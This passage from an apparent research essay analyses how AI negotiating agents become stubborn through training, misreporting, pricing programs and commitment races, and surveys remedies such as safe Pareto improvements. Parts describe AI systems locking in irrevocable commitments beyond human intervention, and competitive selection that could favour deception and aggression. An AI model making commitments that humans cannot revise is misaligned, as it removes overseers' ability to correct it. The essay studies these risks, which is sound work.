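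Joint training can also get stuck. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If a buyer and seller failed in all eight attempts at a product and got a reward of 0 each time, neither would learn to concede, however much both could gain. A penalty for failure wouldn't help, since all eight attempts would still get the same reward, but some randomness in the agents' offers would usually produce an occasional deal. Refusals disappear slowly in the ultimatum game for a similar reason, because an agent that almost never accepts has almost no chance to learn that accepting earns more.

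Researchers have used self-play, in which a model negotiates with copies of itself, to improve language-model negotiators. Hua and colleagues cite Fu and colleagues (2023), who combined self-play with written feedback, and Liao and colleagues (2024), who alternated it with imitation. According to Liu and colleagues, the 2023 method changed only the model's prompt and not its weights, so it can't show how gradient updates would affect two agents that are both becoming tougher.

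O'Neill and colleagues warn that self-play may also fail to prepare an agent for opponents with different goals and abilities. A model that always bargains with its own copy may settle on a convention that works only with that copy, as agents from separate runs did in Stastny and colleagues' experiments.

### Would more varied training help?

If narrow training leaves agents with rigid habits, training them on a wider range of bargains might make them more flexible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training favors reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without such reasoning. In that essay's toy model, the rarer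 this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to prevail.

A simplified calculation, which comes from neither work, shows the logic. Suppose a model has a separate habit for each kind of bargain and also a general method of working out what pays. At the start, each habit is 100 times as likely to guide the model's behavior as the general method. A whole training run multiplies the odds of anything it reinforces throughout by e⁶, or about 400. With n kinds of bargain, the general method gets reinforcement in all of them, while each habit gets it in only one, so a habit's odds grow by a factor of e^(6/n). The general method overtakes the habits when

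6 × (1 − 1/n) > ln 100 = 4.6

This requires at least five kinds of bargain. With four or fewer, the habits still dominate at the end of training.

But a fixed demand can be a general habit. A rule such as "never accept less than 60 percent of the surplus" works for both cologne and Christmas trees, provided the agent can estimate the surplus. A reader commenting on *Physics of RL* makes a similar point about arithmetic, which is useful in many environments but unrelated to seeking reward. Liu and colleagues trained their buyer on products from 18 categories, but against only one kind of seller. More variety in the products would do little to discourage a fixed demand.

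Variety among opponents matters much more. Suppose that most opponents eventually accept 40 out of 100, but a fraction f never offer more than 40. An agent that always insists on 60 averages 60 × (1 − f). An adaptive agent that holds out until the last moment and then accepts the best available offer averages 60 − 20f.

| Opponents that never yield | Agent that always insists on 60 | Adaptive agent |
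|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| 1 in 20 | 57 | 59 |
| 1 in 2 | 30 | 50 |

If every opponent in training yields, a stubborn agent and an adaptive one earn the same reward, so training favors neither. Even a few opponents that never yield give the adaptive agent an advantage. Training could also vary the penalty for failing to reach a deal, so that the agent learns when a poor deal is better than none.

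Hua and colleagues showed that one model can learn several kinds of negotiation. They trained a single model on all six games, one after another, and it averaged 0.627, about the same as the six specialists' average of 0.619. When they reversed the main principles behind their training order and put the meeting game last, the average fell to 0.562. So varied training overall may not be enough if the last stage is narrow, because that stage can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

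More varied training wouldn't necessarily make agents less demanding. In the table above, the adaptive agent gives in only to opponents that never yield, so it would lose fewer deals with them. It demands as much as the stubborn agent from everyone else, including opponents that usually give way.

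## Stubbornness chosen by developers and users

A firm can make an adaptive purchasing agent stubborn without training it to be, either by ordering it never to accept less than 60 or by misinforming it about what a deal is worth. Economists call this strategic delegation, in which a principal (the party with something at stake) gains by sending an agent whose aims differ from its own.

A common finding is that a principal does well to send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than the principal is. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace this idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work. Fershtman and Judd applied it to price competition in 1987. A firm has limited control over what a human negotiator wants, but it can choose an AI agent's aims quite freely. Hadfield and Koh warn that this freedom could start a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus.

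The rebate of 100 shows how this could happen. Suppose each firm tells its agent what the pooled order costs it in extra storage. The agents disclose these figures to each other and evenly split whatever remains after covering them. The true costs are zero, so honest firms get 50 each. If firm A reports a cost of 20, the agents see only 80 to share, and A gets 20 plus half of 80, or 60. In general, if A reports a and B reports b, A gets

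(100 + a − b) / 2

as long as the two reports add up to no more than 100. Above that, the agents see no gain from a deal and walk away. Each firm gains half a point from every point it adds to its report, until the reports total 100 and each firm's share equals its own report. The firms are then playing the Nash demand game with false costs instead of demands, even though both agents are flexible. If both report 60, both get nothing.

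In the cost test, an agent given a false cost of 60 behaves like one whose firm really has that cost. Only someone who knows the firm's true costs could tell that the firm had made its agent stubborn.

Delegation of this kind works only if the other side observes it or learns its effects. As in the evolutionary models, a hidden commitment is useless in a single simultaneous bargain.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested prompts that showed both agents how much of a deal's value each side kept after each round of delay. It compared results when a firm's stated figure did and did not match its real one, against a counterpart that kept 90 percent per round. When the firm really kept 70 percent, stating 90 in the prompt gave the best average result for seven of nine models as sellers, but for only three of nine as buyers. When the firm really kept 90 percent, five of the nine models did better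 as buyers if the prompt stated a lower figure. Making an agent more patient therefore does not always help the firm, even when the other side can see that patience.

### Misreporting to a learning agent

An agent that learns from play can respond to instructions given to its opponent without seeing them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, analyzed users who enter parameters, such as their costs, into learning agents. The agents then play the same game many times, each pursuing the payoff implied by its user's reported parameters. The users' real payoffs depend on their true parameters and the agents' average play, so choosing what to report is itself a game between the users.

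The agents minimize regret, which means that in the long run no single fixed action would have earned an agent noticeably more than its actual play did. Many standard learning algorithms have this property.

In one example, two firms choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit really costs 1/2 to make. If the firms report costs of x₁ and x₂, the agents' average play approaches the Nash equilibrium for those costs, in which firm 1 produces

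(1 + x₂ − 2x₁) / 3

With honest reports, each firm produces 1/6 and the price is 2/3. Each earns 1/6 × (2/3 − 1/2), or 1/36.

Suppose firm 1 understates its cost. Its agent produces more, which lowers the price, and firm 2's agent learns to produce less. If firm 2 reports honestly and firm 1 reports a cost of x₁, firm 1's real profit is x₁ × (1.5 − 2x₁) / 9, which is highest when x₁ is 3/8.

| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | Real profits |
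|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

Firm 1's false report raises its own profit by 12.5 percent and cuts firm 2's by 44 percent. But firm 2 can misreport too. In equilibrium both report 2/5, and each earns 28 percent less than if both had been honest. Neither can recover the loss by itself, because a firm that went back to reporting 1/2 would earn only about 1/56.

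The 1/32 in the middle row equals firm 1's Stackelberg payoff. Kolumbus and Nisan prove a related result for games in which one player has a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the other player does. That player's user has a reason to misreport if the player could earn more by committing first to a different action and the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports.

The reputation example with the weekly supplier works in much the same way. Bidding list price never earns the purchasing agent less than bidding low, and it earns 20 instead of 0 when the supplier asks for list price. An agent told the true value of the goods therefore tends to learn to bid list price, the supplier's agent learns to ask for it, and the firm earns 20 a week. If the firm instead tells its agent that the goods are worth 30 less than they are, buying at list price looks like a loss of 10, so the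 agent learns to avoid it. The supplier's agent then earns nothing by asking for list price and learns to ask for the low price. The firm earns 60 a week, its Stackelberg payoff.

Neither agent needs to understand strategy for this to work. Kolumbus and Nisan describe regret-minimizing agents as having no "theory of mind", because they never try to punish or influence each other. The user does the strategic thinking by predicting how the other agent will learn. A plain gradient leaves out an agent's effect on its opponent's later learning, but whoever writes the reward can account for that effect. Ordinary training on that reward can then produce a hard bargainer.

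Misreporting doesn't always hurt the users as a group. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, both users end up better off than if they had reported honestly. In games similar to matching pennies, where one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ, the equilibrium misreports cancel out.

### Pricing programs as commitments

Many sellers already hand decisions to programs that they rarely revise. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) models a market in which each seller picks a rule that sets its price based on its competitor's. Each seller is committed to its rule until its next chance to revise it.

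Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, distinguish this commitment from speed, the ability to react before a rival can change its price again. In their model of two firms, one has a pricing program and the other maximizes its current profit. The table gives their numerical example, with each advantage at its maximum.

| The program provides | Program's price | Rival's price | Program owner's profit | Rival's profit |
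|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither advantage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

Committing to a high price mostly helps the rival, which can charge a little less and win customers. In a bargain over a fixed total, a commitment helps the side that makes it, so results about pricing don't directly apply to purchasing agents.

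A program with both advantages charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15. If the rival charges anything else, the program immediately switches to its most profitable reply, which leaves the rival no better off. Without commitment, the owner would be tempted to undercut the rival's 2.15 and earn about 1.4 at once. The committed program earns 1.21 in every period, more than the 1.00 each firm would get by colluding. This program is closer to an extorter than to a stubborn type, because its rule depends on what the rival does.

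The rival doesn't have to know about the program. If it experiments with its own price and watches its profits, price cuts will look unprofitable because the program reacts so fast. In simulations by Brown and MacKay, prices quickly approached the same outcome when the rival used a learning rule.

A seller may not need to threaten its rival to raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) studies a seller facing a regret-minimizing program and finds that the seller can push prices above the competitive level even with a strategy that ignores the program's prices. Such a seller is closer to the stubborn type because it doesn't respond to its opponent.

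Developers can also make a partial commitment by slowing an agent's learning. In the route-choice game in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025), agents that all share one learning rate do best when it is about 0.6. But if everyone else uses 0.6, a single designer does best with a rate of about 0.01, which makes the agent's policy almost fixed. If the other agents learn slowly, the designer does better with an agent that learns fast.

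Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, identify when slower learning can be more profitable for two firms whose pricing programs gradually learn to undercut each other. If undercutting gains more against a low-price rival than against a high-price one, a firm that cuts its price quickly also speeds up its rival's cuts. Each firm may then prefer a moderate learning rate. In one example, the best rate is about 9 percent below the rival's. If undercutting gains more against a high-price rival, each firm wants to learn as fast as possible.

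### Choosing among finished agents

Training that updates an agent after each bargain penalizes it for refusing an offer of 40, because refusing earns 0. A developer choosing between finished agents compares their totals over many bargains. Suppose one agent always demands 60. It gets nothing in its first 20 bargains, while its opponents are still learning, and 60 in each of the next 80, for a total of 4,800. An agent that always accepts 40 totals 4,000, so the developer picks the stubborn agent. In a test of fewer than 60 bargains, the agent that accepts 40 would score higher.

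Luck can also favor stubborn agents in short tests. Suppose a flexible agent always gets 50, while a stubborn one gets 60 in 80 percent of bargains and nothing in the rest, an average of 48. A developer tests one flexible version and ten stubborn ones on five bargains each. The flexible version scores 250. A stubborn version scores 300 if it succeeds in all five bargains, and there is a 98 percent chance that at least one of the ten does. If each version played 1,000 bargains, the chance that any stubborn version outscored the flexible one would be about 3 percent.

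Real comparisons of language models are noisy enough for this to matter. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten models play one another in five games. They needed about 150 runs of each matchup before the share of differences between models that they could reliably detect leveled off.

Their results for Chicken are evidence against the idea that scores favor stubbornness. One model, Granite 4.1 8B, held out 96 percent of the time and scored 69.6 out of 100. The smaller and larger Granite models never held out and scored 87.5 and 87.3. But each game lasted one round, so no opponent could learn that the 8B model would hold out. In runs of 300 rounds, where some opponents were programs that could learn which model to send, the 8B model scored 78.2 and the other two each scored 86.7. The gap may have narrowed because some opponents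 learned to yield, but yielding still earned more.

Customers may be poor judges of which agent bargains best. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel markets. Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These are large differences given a median price of $12. Yet of the 28 people represented by Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

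Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher, and the effect was not significant after Anthropic adjusted for this. A minimum price limits how far an agent can give in, which a general instruction to be tough does not, so the numbers a user enters may matter more than the style they ask for.

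*Choose Your Agent* (2026) also found that the kind of AI help people preferred was not the kind that performed best. Its 243 participants played three-person bargaining games and could use an AI system that gave advice, commented on their plans or acted for them. If customers choose agents for reasons other than performance, developers will face less market pressure to sell stubborn ones.

### Pressures against stubborn agents

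Repeat business is one reason to avoid a stubborn agent. A firm that splits 100 rebates evenly with a long-term partner earns 50 from each, or 5,000 in total. If it insists on 60 from each and the partner leaves after 83 bargains, it earns 4,980. One participant in Anthropic's Project Deal asked for a friendly agent because the other traders were coworkers. But partners leave only if they notice the poor terms, and Project Deal participants rated deals made by the stronger and weaker models as equally fair.

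A company that sells the same agent to many firms also has to consider what happens when two copies negotiate with each other. As in Ellingsen's model, insisting on 60 percent beats an even split only if more than five-sixths of opponents yield, so it no longer does once a sixth of them are copies of the same stubborn agent. A small vendor could therefore profit from selling a stubborn agent, but if a vendor with half the market sold one, many of its customers' deals would fail because both sides were using it.

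Commitments are also weaker when a firm can revoke them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which delegating to an agent committed participants because they could not change course during the game. A purchasing firm, by contrast, can usually log in and change its agent's limit. If firm B loses 2 percent of a deal's value per day and expects firm A to agree to an even split at its next review, B will wait up to 11 days for 50 percent instead of taking 40 percent now. B would therefore not concede to a limit that A reviews every week.

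Developers generally hide their system prompts, as Hadfield and Koh note, so a counterpart can't tell whether an agent's limit is real. A real limit therefore works no better than a bluff until the agent has built a reputation for refusing.

Existing law does little to discourage developers from building stubborn agents. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), high prices set by autonomous programs that never communicate are generally lawful. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that antitrust law can't solve the problem because the harm doesn't require collusion, and they propose regulating when and how firms set prices. A firm that orders its agent to refuse 50 makes no agreement with a competitor either, so antitrust law seems unlikely to apply.

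Marketplaces could set their own rules, for example on how often sellers may change prices and which software they may use. But Brown and MacKay find that a platform that cares mainly about sellers' profits has a reason to allow fast, committed pricing programs. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) also models the design of agents as a game whose equilibria can be collectively harmful, and argues for mediators that realign designers' incentives. In the rebate example, the supplier could act as a mediator by paying each firm 50 whenever their agents fail to agree. Neither agent would then accept less than 50, and demanding more would gain nothing. This would be harder in an ordinary price negotiation, because the mediator would have to know what the item was worth to each side.

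## Commitment races

A firm that gains by deploying a stubborn purchasing agent gains most if it deploys it before its partner deploys one. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this advantage could push AI systems to commit before they know enough to do so safely.

The argument begins with agents that judge every option only by its expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others if they are likely to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless a reputation for giving in would harm it more than resisting. Others can gain by committing to a position because the agent will adjust to it.

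An agent gains more by committing earlier. If one driver in a game of Chicken throws out the steering wheel, the other does best to swerve. What counts as earlier depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it decides, not necessarily on clock time. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment has a reason to yield to it, so each agent gains by committing before it has learned much. They would all do better if everyone thought for longer before committing.

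Commitments made in ignorance may then be incompatible. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but disagree about what bullying is. One counts any demand that exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

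The two standards can differ considerably. Suppose firms A and B share the rebate of 100, but B can use at most 50 of it. Nash's solution is 50–50. Under the other standard, A gets about 67 and B gets 33, because the most A could get is twice the most B could get. If A insists on 67 and B on 50, each thinks the other is bullying it, and their demands exceed the rebate by 17.

Kokotajlo holds these claims weakly and doesn't consider disaster the default outcome. One objection is that threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could commit simply by altering its code, could more easily prove that it had done so, and might suffer less from retaliation or a bad reputation. These differences might make committing easy for AI systems, but whether an AI system benefits from committing depends on how many others have already done so.

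### When committing stops paying

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of Chicken with these payoffs, the row agent's first:

| | Dares | Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to commit to daring, and let p be the probability that its rival has already committed. An uncommitted rival will see the agent's commitment and swerve, so committing earns 5(1 − p) − 9p on average. An agent that stays flexible swerves against a committed rival and otherwise gets 3, for an average of p + 3(1 − p). Committing is better if

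2(1 − p) > 10p

which means that p must be below 1/6, or about 17 percent. If a crash cost 99 instead of 9, the threshold would be only 2 percent.

Fear of losing the race raises the threshold. If the agent expects an uncommitted rival to commit soon unless the agent does so first, staying flexible earns 1 in either case, and committing is better as long as p is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. Two agents that expect each other to hurry will therefore accept a greater risk of a crash than two that expect each other to wait.

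Stubborn types also count toward p, because a rival that won't swerve is equally dangerous whether it reached that policy by reasoning or acquired it in training. The more stubborn types there are, the less a reasoning agent gains by committing.

Agents could avoid crashes if each saw the other's commitment immediately. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may do this before either learns of the other's commitment.

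If two AIs rush to commit, they are much more likely to do so before either can verify the other's commitment. Suppose verification takes an hour. If both AIs lock in their demands at random times during a day, there is an 8 percent chance that they do so within an hour of each other. If both choose random times in the first two hours, the chance is 75 percent.

Each AI could instead demand 60 percent unless it discovers that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that each might worry that the other would exploit this exception by demanding more, and so might prefer to commit unconditionally.

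### A race that no one intends

Kokotajlo's agents commit because they have worked out how others will respond. An agent that training has made stubborn needs no such reasoning. It may keep demanding 60 even when most rivals are committed, whereas a reasoning agent would stop once the share of committed rivals reached the threshold. But an agent following a habit has no motive to commit before others do.

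Selection can still favor haste. In the following illustration, each agent in a large population has a fixed round in which it irrevocably demands 60. If its opponent has already done so, it accepts 40 instead. Two agents that commit in the same round get nothing. Some agents never commit, and they split the rebate evenly with one another. If successful strategies spread by replicator dynamics, any population that starts with some agents of every kind settles at the following mix:

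| Rounds in which agents can commit | Commit in the first round | Never commit | Bargains that fail | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 4% | 48 |
| 3 | 26% | 46% | 11% | 44.6 |
| 10 | 33% | 3% | 19% | 40.3 |

Agents commit earlier and earlier because doing so earns more, not because any of them tries to win a race. This continues until so many commit in the first round that they often meet one another. With ten rounds, they earn hardly more than the 40 they would get by always yielding. The rounds could also stand for release dates, since a developer that releases an agent later can train it against those already on the market.

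Selection also limits the damage from commitment races, because agents that cause bargains to fail earn less. This only works if there are many bargains and the failures are survivable. Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with a rare conflict between very powerful systems, where there may have been no earlier failures to learn from.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss how AI systems are selected by gradient descent and by the choices of developers, customers and regulators. They think competitive training could plausibly favor aggression, vengefulness and deception, particularly if developers select systems for outperforming others. Models may also learn habits from human data that make bargaining harder, such as treating every interaction as zero-sum or judging fairness in their own favor.

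Evidence that training selects for stubbornness in language models is still limited. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which models played a social dilemma over several generations, and later agents inherited successful strategies. Groups of Claude models cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 models started at about 70 percent and declined, while Gemini models were often below 60 percent. The same selection process can evidently affect models differently, but this experiment measured cooperation, not insistence on a demand. Hammond and colleagues list as an open question whether rewarding agents for relative performance makes them more prone to conflict.

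### Commitments that someone can revise

A trained disposition to hold firm may not last. A developer can retrain the model or change its instructions, and a capable agent might give in when it foresees a damaging conflict. A rival that knows this has less reason to yield.

Even so, a commitment that the rival doubts can work when a crash would be very bad for the rival. With the Chicken payoffs above, a rival should swerve if it thinks the agent has more than a 1/6 chance of holding firm. In a slower bargain, the rival can wait for the agent to change its mind, as with the purchasing agent whose firm reviews its limit every week.

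Developers who want a stronger commitment may therefore make it harder to undo. Hammond and colleagues warn that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand control to AI systems. They compare this to Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system for guaranteeing nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Its automatic response strengthened deterrence but left little chance of stopping a launch once the system was triggered.

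Hammond and colleagues recommend restricting where AI agents can make such commitments and developing fair ways for agents to renegotiate them. They don't propose preventing all commitments, because binding promises can also make cooperation possible. For example, an AI system that could prove it would erase private information might be easier to trust than a person who promised to forget it.

### Would capable agents solve the problem?

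A 2025 essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, disputes that agents must hurry to commit. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, a system much more capable than people. According to the essay, such a system could think about game theory for any length of time, provided it committed before examining its rival's commitment. It could then choose a moderate demand and punish a rival for demanding too much, in proportion to the excess.

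In the essay's example, two agents each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie. They divide it equally, but each then destroys whatever the other has above 49 percent. Each also destroys a further half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each agent's final share, x, satisfies

x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x)

so both end up with 47. A small disagreement therefore wastes 6 percent of the pie instead of all of it. By the same rule, two agents that each demanded 60 would end up with 20, which is a large loss but still better than nothing.

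Within days, the essay's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its rule and yield to any rival that had committed to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. This would avoid a fight without encouraging such demands, since these rivals wouldn't know about the exception. But if capable agents reason this way, blindly committing to an extreme demand becomes advantageous again. The author still thinks graded punishment might stop small overlaps from becoming disasters.

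*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) explains why intelligent agents might knowingly risk a conflict that leaves everyone worse off. In the Chicken game above, an agent that puts p at 10 percent expects 3.6 from committing and 2.8 from staying flexible. If the rival turns out to have committed already, both will regret the result, but committing was still the better choice given what the agent knew.

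More intelligence also makes the opponent harder to deal with. Soto (2024), in a discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, compares the problem to beating a copy of oneself at Go. As agents become more capable, they get better at coordinating, but also at getting a larger share for themselves. Concluding that the problem will disappear requires assuming that their ability to coordinate grows faster than their ability to get a larger share.

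### Updateless agents

Another proposed solution is to build updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best before they received any information, even if they later learn something that makes a different action look better.

Soto illustrates this with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, someone asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, that person gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100, or $450. An ordinary agent that has made no commitment keeps its money once it sees heads, while an updateless agent pays.

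An updateless agent seems to have no need to enter a commitment race. It can find out that a rival has committed and still respond as it would have wanted to before finding out, so the information shouldn't weaken its position. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a comment on Soto's essay that such an agent therefore has no reason to avoid learning.

Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn. But each must still use its initial beliefs to decide which information should affect its actions. An agent that responds to its rival's demand can avoid a crash, but the rival may exploit this. Ignoring the demand makes the agent harder to exploit but more likely to crash. No rule is best for every set of initial beliefs.

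DiGiovanni notes that two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are essentially playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. With the payoffs above, if each initially gives the other a 10 percent chance of daring, both dare and get −9. If each puts the chance at 20 percent, both swerve and get 3. Being updateless doesn't ensure that their initial beliefs are accurate or compatible.

It is also unclear whether training would select updateless agents. Soto suggests that agents that gamble on their initial beliefs may not survive as long as more cautious ones. For example, suppose holding out increases an agent's resources by 20 percent nine times out of ten and destroys 80 percent of them the tenth time, while adapting always adds 5 percent. Holding out returns more on average, at 10 percent per encounter. But after 90 successes and 10 crashes, an agent that holds out has only 1.4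 times its original resources, while one that adapts has about 130 times.

Soto also gives the opposite argument, that adaptive agents might lose most of their resources to exploiters. DiGiovanni doubts that being updateless is an advantage in general. Selection favors a policy that makes observers treat the agent better, but where no one can observe the policy, sticking to it may only hurt the agent.

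### Refusing to reward commitment

Agents could also try to deter commitments by sometimes refusing to yield to them. In the Chicken game above, suppose an agent dares 15 percent of the time against a committed rival. The rival then gets 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 9 = 2.9 on average. It would get 3 if both swerved, so it no longer gains by committing.

The policy does badly against rivals that can't be deterred. The agent's expected payoff against each of them is −0.5, compared with 1 if it always swerved. But always swerving would give every rival a reason to commit. Deterrence is better overall as long as fewer than 4/7 of rivals (57 percent) would commit regardless.

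DiGiovanni objects that a refusal deters only rivals that take it into account. A rival may deliberately commit without considering the agent's policy, for the same reason the agent doesn't want to adapt to the rival's. Insisting on fair terms would solve the problem if nearly all capable agents did so and had the same idea of fairness, but DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect this.

Refusal also can't persuade an agent to yield if its stubbornness is a habit left by training. But it can make such agents less common if developers count failed bargains against them when deciding which agents to keep or train further.

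A reader of DiGiovanni's essay asked why people shouldn't leave these problems to future AI systems. DiGiovanni, who expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, replied that skill at other tasks doesn't guarantee skill at handling commitment races. People might also build bad commitments into early systems, and establishing credible cooperative commitments could take time. The concern about early commitments is the hardest to dismiss, because greater ability may not help a later system that can't undo them.

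### Safe Pareto improvements

Some researchers look for ways to make conflicts over incompatible demands less harmful, rather than trying to stop agents from making those demands. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, and at least one better off in some cases, however they would have bargained originally. The agents don't need to agree on who would have won or what would be fair.

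Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on the Chicken game above. Player 2 can also concede outright, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never do this in the ordinary game because swerving always earns more. But conceding raises the highest possible total payoff from 6 to 8, so both players could gain if they agreed to share it.

They do this by playing a substitute game with tokens, whose moves have no effect except through a binding agreement about what happens next. If at least one player chooses the swerve token, player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it part of the 8. If both choose the dare token, a lottery decides between a crash, with probability 5/12, and the outcome in which both swerve. The average payoffs are:

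| | Dare token | Swerve token |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare token** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Swerve token** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the incentives are unchanged. A player should still dare only if it thinks there is less than a 1/6 chance that the other will. But each outcome is now at least as good for both players as it was in the original game.

Making crashes less harmful could, on its own, leave players worse off. If each player lost 2 in a crash instead of 9 and the other payoffs stayed the same, daring would be worthwhile whenever the other player's chance of daring was below 40 percent. In the equilibrium where both players choose at random, crashes would rise from 1 in 36 games to 16 in 100, and the average payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2. In the token game, crashes remain possible but the average payoff is 3.83.

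Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players treat two games with the same strategic structure in the same way, but language models may not. In the Chicken experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, changing the letters that stood for the moves changed which agent gave way. Developers would need to test whether an agent plays the token game as it would have played the original.

Another approach is to give an agent a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that rivals can threaten instead of something valuable. Suppose a rival might threaten to damage a firm's warehouse. The firm could build its agent to respond to a threat to delete a worthless file exactly as it would to a threat to the warehouse. If the rival then threatens the file and deletes it, the firm loses nothing important. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) aims to make language-model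 agents respond the same way to both kinds of threat. It stresses that the surrogate goal must be credible, since a rival that doubts it will threaten the warehouse instead.

### When agents would agree to an improvement

A change that benefits everyone once a conflict has begun may still look risky beforehand. An agent could worry that its willingness to soften the conflict would encourage its rival to demand more.

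*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when this worry is unfounded. In its model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's code before choosing an action. A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both players used their ordinary programs. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they switch to it. Otherwise, each acts as the player's ordinary program would.

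In one example, two AI assistants (players 1 and 2) are scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and the second slot has the reverse values. A third slot is worth 1 to each. If both insist on their favorite slot, no meeting takes place and each gets 0. With renegotiation, they could fall back on the third slot and get 1 each.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player prefers some form of renegotiation if two conditions hold. First, players must be certain that if no renegotiation occurs, others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Second, they must prefer a program that can renegotiate to one that can't when both have the same expected payoff.

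Players might still propose different improvements. Under similar assumptions, each player is willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning an outcome where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In the scheduling example, this guarantees each player a payoff of 1. The fallback doesn't reward an assistant for being stubborn, because its player would also have received 1 if the assistant had conceded to the other side's favorite slot.

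The guarantee's usefulness depends on the range of possible demands. If the purchasing agents can demand only 40, 50 or 60, the lowest efficient payoff is 40, so two agents that both insist on 60 would get at least 40 each. If either could demand the entire rebate, the lowest efficient payoff would be 0, so the guarantee would be worthless.

DiGiovanni and colleagues call their setting idealized because real agents may be unable to read each other's code perfectly. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that agents may be less willing to participate if they think the other side will raise its original demands because it expects conflict to be less harmful. Each may therefore require evidence that the other would have made the same demand anyway, which is hard to verify.

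### How agents could lose the option

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help. Its main concern is lock-out, in which an earlier decision makes these improvements impossible or removes the incentive to use them. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could reduce this risk by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult a human.

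The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. It plans to test when current models endorse decisions that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. In its experience, models mostly reason poorly about these improvements, even when given substantial background information.

Stubborn types could create the same problem without anyone deciding to reject an improvement. Two agents that will never accept less than 60 would turn down a fallback of 40 each, even though they would otherwise get nothing. Before they met, a developer would have to train or instruct them to accept the fallback, and they would then no longer be pure stubborn types as defined here.
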